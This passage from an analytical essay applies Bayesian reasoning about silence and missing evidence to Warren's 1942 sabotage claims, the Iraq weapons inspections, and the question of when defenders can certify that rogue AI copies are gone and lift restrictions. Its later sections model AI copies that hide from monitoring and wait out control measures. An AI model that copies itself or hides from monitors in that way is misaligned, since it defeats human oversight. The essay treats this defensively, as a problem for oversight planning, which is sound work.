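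The intuition that silence points to a skilled hider is partly right. The table uses the earlier example, in which a threat, if present, has a 20% chance of being a perfect hider.

| | At the start | After 36 silent months |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50% | 82.1% |
| Ordinary threat | 40% | 1.5% |
| Perfect hider | 10% | 16.4% |

Silence has almost ruled out the ordinary threat, which raises the probabilities of a perfect hider and of no threat by the same factor. A threat of any kind is therefore less likely than before. An analyst can fairly say that if something is there, it is hiding well, but the silence is not a reason to think that something is there.

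### When silence should arouse suspicion

The argument fails if harmless events, such as a faulty program or an engineer working at an odd hour, can set off alarms when there is no threat. Suppose they do so in 10% of months. With no threat, the chance of a year without alarms is 0.9^12, or about 28%. A hider that suppresses every alarm makes a silent year certain, and therefore about 3.5 times as likely as it would be with no threat. Silence is then evidence of hiding, and an analyst who initially put the probability of such a hider at 5% should raise it to about 16%.

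How strongly silence suggests hiding depends on how often harmless alarms normally occur. If they occurred in only 1% of months, a silent year would be 89% likely with nothing wrong, so it would be only 1.13 times as likely if a hiding threat were suppressing every alarm.

The effect of silence on the probability of a threat also depends on how many possible threats would suppress every alarm. An ordinary threat would leave the harmless alarms alone and add some of its own. If it had a 10% monthly chance of setting off an alarm, a year with no alarms of either kind would be only 8% likely. A silent year therefore raises the overall probability of a threat only if more than about 22% of possible threats would suppress every alarm. Below that share, a silent year lowers the probability.

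A careful hider would leave the harmless alarms in place, because it wants the record to look like that of a system with nothing wrong. In this example, such a record usually contains an alarm or two a year. If the hider removed only its own traces, a silent year would be equally likely with or without it, and the ratio would return to 1.

Broken sensors would also make silence certain, so they are a rival explanation to hiding. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance of a hider that suppresses everything, a 10% chance that the sensors have failed, and an 85% chance that all is well. After a silent year, the chance of a hider rises to 13% and the chance of broken sensors to 26%. Silence raises both by the same factor, so it cannot favour one over the other. Detecting a positive control would count against both, but if the control went undetected, someone would have to examine the sensors.

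### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

In February 1942, less than three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, a congressional committee in San Francisco heard evidence on removing people of Japanese descent from areas of military importance. Nobody had reported any sabotage on the Pacific coast, and some people concluded that nobody had planned any. California's attorney general, Earl Warren, who supported removal, called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (*Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*). He said it convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that the enemy had timed the sabotage for a later date.

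The committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs "would be fools to tip their hands now". Warren agreed, because scattered attacks would have put the authorities on alert.

This is a sensible description of how a disciplined network might behave, and it explains why a few quiet weeks were weak evidence against one. But quiet weeks were at least as likely if there was no network. If a network was certain to wait, quiet was about equally likely with or without it, so the quiet gave Warren no reason to become more confident. For plots in general, quiet was less likely with a plot than without one, because some saboteurs would have been impatient or careless. If half of all possible plots would have produced an attack by then, someone who had thought a plot 10% likely should have lowered that estimate to about 5%.

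Warren also found it suspicious that no Japanese residents had informed the authorities. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident, wherever born, had ever told them about subversion or disloyalty. None had, whereas German and Italian residents often came forward. His argument resembles the case of the missing harmless alarms because he claimed that an innocent community would have spoken up more, but people who knew of no subversion had nothing to report.

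The police were also poorly placed to hear of it. They had instructions to pass any information to the FBI without investigating it, and Warren compared their position to fighting blindfolded. The FBI and the military authorities had found no evidence of spying or sabotage, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021), but Warren dismissed this as immaterial.

About two-thirds of the nearly 100,000 people of Japanese descent in California had been born in the United States. When a congressman asked whether there was any way to know if one of them was loyal, Warren said there was none. An act of sabotage would have confirmed the danger, the lack of sabotage seemed to confirm it too, and no individual could offer evidence against it. The government later removed Japanese Americans from the coast and interned them.

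### Iraq's unrecorded destruction of its weapons

Weapons inspectors in Iraq, unlike Warren, had a record of past concealment to point to. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq kept many of them back. In March 1992 it admitted this to UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, but claimed to have secretly destroyed the weapons the previous summer.

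An UNSCOM briefing reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) explains why inspectors could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed the weapons. Iraq wrote in 1997 that the destruction had been "entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it. Iraq had also planted, moved and removed pieces of weapons at some destruction sites. It claimed to have destroyed 15 missile warheads at a site called Nibai on 9 July 1991, but aerial photographs from that day showed neither warheads nor destruction. For years it gave a false date for the destruction of some launchers and coached its staff to support the story.

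A false account of how Iraq destroyed a weapon does not show that the weapon survived, and other Iraqi accounts proved correct. But UNSCOM could not certify that weapons were gone when it had no reliable account of what had happened to them.

By February 2003, a new UN commission had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found only a few empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003). One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were still unaccounted for. According to a United Nations transcript, Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council not to jump to the conclusion that the agent existed, but he did not rule it out. That was a fair reading, because records were likely to be missing whether Iraq had kept the agent or secretly destroyed it.

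American intelligence agencies were much less careful. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons, and probably had chemical weapons, up to 500 tonnes of them. *Case Study: Iraq*, by a presidential commission that investigated these errors, describes how an earlier mistake contributed to them. In November 1990 the agencies had detected no coordinated nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. Having missed a hidden programme once, analysts became too quick to conclude that Iraq was hiding weapons.

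Some analysts treated contrary evidence as further proof of deception. The commission describes the result as "a theory that almost could not be disproved". Iraq said it wanted certain aluminium tubes for rockets, and the tubes had the same material and dimensions as those in rockets it had declared in 1996. Analysts called this a cover story and concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium. Several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to regard such reports as disinformation.

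The agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of Iraq's suspected weapons programmes between 2001 and 2002. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, so they mistook activity that appeared in the extra images for new activity on the ground.

### How much Iraq's behaviour should have counted

The commission does not blame analysts for starting with a strong suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons and had deceived inspectors for years. But evasive behaviour is evidence of weapons only if a country without weapons would be less evasive. Saddam Hussein had a reason to destroy his stockpiles, because he wanted sanctions lifted, and a reason to keep people guessing, because he wanted to look strong at home and abroad. Suppose a regime like his would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time if it had weapons and 70% of the time if it did not. Obstruction would multiply the odds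 that it had weapons by only about 1.4.

The empty inspections should have counted as evidence against Iraq having stockpiles. If an analyst was 90% sure that the stockpiles existed, and inspectors had a 60% chance of finding them if they did, finding none should have lowered the analyst's confidence to 78%. The analyst could still reasonably have expected Iraq to have weapons.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,750 staff, visited 1,200 suspect sites. In October 2004 Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told senators he judged that Iraq had retained no stocks, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). He could not settle every question, and people were still finding a few chemical rounds from before 1991. Iraq had also developed missiles that exceeded the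 permitted range, and Duelfer believed that Saddam intended to revive other programmes once sanctions ended. But the stockpiles that inspectors had been unable to rule out were largely absent.

Duelfer warned that missing evidence was hard to interpret in Iraq because Saddam often guided his officials by implication and left little in writing. The CIA's review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, criticised analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour from an Iraqi point of view. According to a passage of the review quoted by Time, clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward openness seemed to confirm that Iraq was still concealing evidence.

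People who delete rogue AI copies could leave a similar gap. A company that finds ten copies and hurriedly wipes the machines might later be unable to show how many copies there were or whether the wipes worked. If the company recorded each deletion as it happened, with an outside witness, a certifier would have evidence that years of further searching might not provide.

### Deciding when to lift emergency measures

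Surviving copies may do serious harm if defenders lift restrictions, but keeping the restrictions when no copies exist hurts people for nothing. Iraq shows how severe that needless harm can be. Duelfer said that sanctions took an enormous toll on Iraqi society, although they also limited Saddam's ambitions. According to Time, the war that followed killed 4,486 American and 318 allied troops, along with untold thousands of Iraqis.

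A decision threshold weighs one cost against the other. Suppose restrictions on computing cost $2 billion a year, and lifting them while copies survive would lead to $100 billion of damage that another year of restrictions would prevent. If the residual probability is 5%, lifting them has an expected cost of $5 billion, so keeping them is cheaper. If it is 1%, the expected cost is $1 billion, and lifting them is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at 2%. In general,

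**threshold = cost of keeping the measure / damage it would prevent**

Measures with different costs have different thresholds. The table shows how many silent months should pass before defenders lift each measure. It assumes even odds at the start, a 10% monthly detection probability, and that each measure could prevent the $100 billion of damage by itself.

| Measure | Annual cost | Threshold | Months of silence needed | Months if 1% of threats are perfect hiders |
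|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network shutdown | $20 billion | 20% | 14 | 14 |
| Restrictions on computing | $2 billion | 2% | 37 | 44 |
| Monitoring | $0.1 billion | 0.1% | 66 | Never |

Defenders can reopen the networks before they are nearly certain the threat is gone, and keep the cheaper measures in place for longer. In the last column, monitoring never ends because the probability that the threat remains can't fall below about 1%, which is ten times the threshold for ending monitoring.

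These figures assume that another year of a measure would prevent the damage. If the copies would instead wait and do the same damage a year later, the measure only delays it. At a 3% discount rate, a year's delay is worth about $2.9 billion, which raises the threshold for the $2 billion restrictions to 69%. Expensive measures are therefore hard to justify against copies that would wait, unless defenders can use the extra time to find them.

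Very large potential damage lowers the threshold for keeping the same restrictions. If surviving copies could do $10 trillion of damage, the threshold is 0.02%, and silence may never bring the residual probability that low. Keeping the restrictions indefinitely might then be right. But the same reasoning could justify almost any measure against almost any imagined disaster, so the starting probability needs supporting evidence.

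High stakes are a reason to act on a lower probability, but they do not make the threat more probable. Before the Iraq war, analysts leaned toward the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they did not explain this in the October 2002 estimate. A policymaker who added a margin to that estimate for the danger to the troops would have counted that danger twice.

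### Saying in advance what would count against the claim

An analyst's probability estimate before a search should equal the average of the estimates that might follow it, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding something would raise the estimate, finding nothing must lower it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that copies exist, and a 10% chance that a search will find something that raises this estimate to 95%. If the search finds nothing, the estimate must fall to about 12%. An analyst who would become more worried after either result is making a mistake, whatever their theory about the target.

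That mistake is easier to catch if the certifier commits to a prediction before the search. It could publish an estimate that any surviving copies would have an 80% chance of producing either an unexplained transfer of a model-sized file or computing work that nobody could match to a customer. It would also state how large a transfer must be to count, who would check it, and that one confirmed case would suspend the certificate. Critics could then dispute the 80% before anyone knew the result. If the certifier cannot name any finding that surviving copies would be likely to produce, the search cannot support a claim that they are gone.

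People who claim that copies are present and hiding should also say what evidence would change their minds, and it should be evidence that someone could realistically obtain. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source would have changed their minds about Iraq. But few Iraqis knew the truth, and the agencies had struggled for years to recruit any Iraqi officials. In practice, hardly anything Iraq did or inspectors found could have met that condition.
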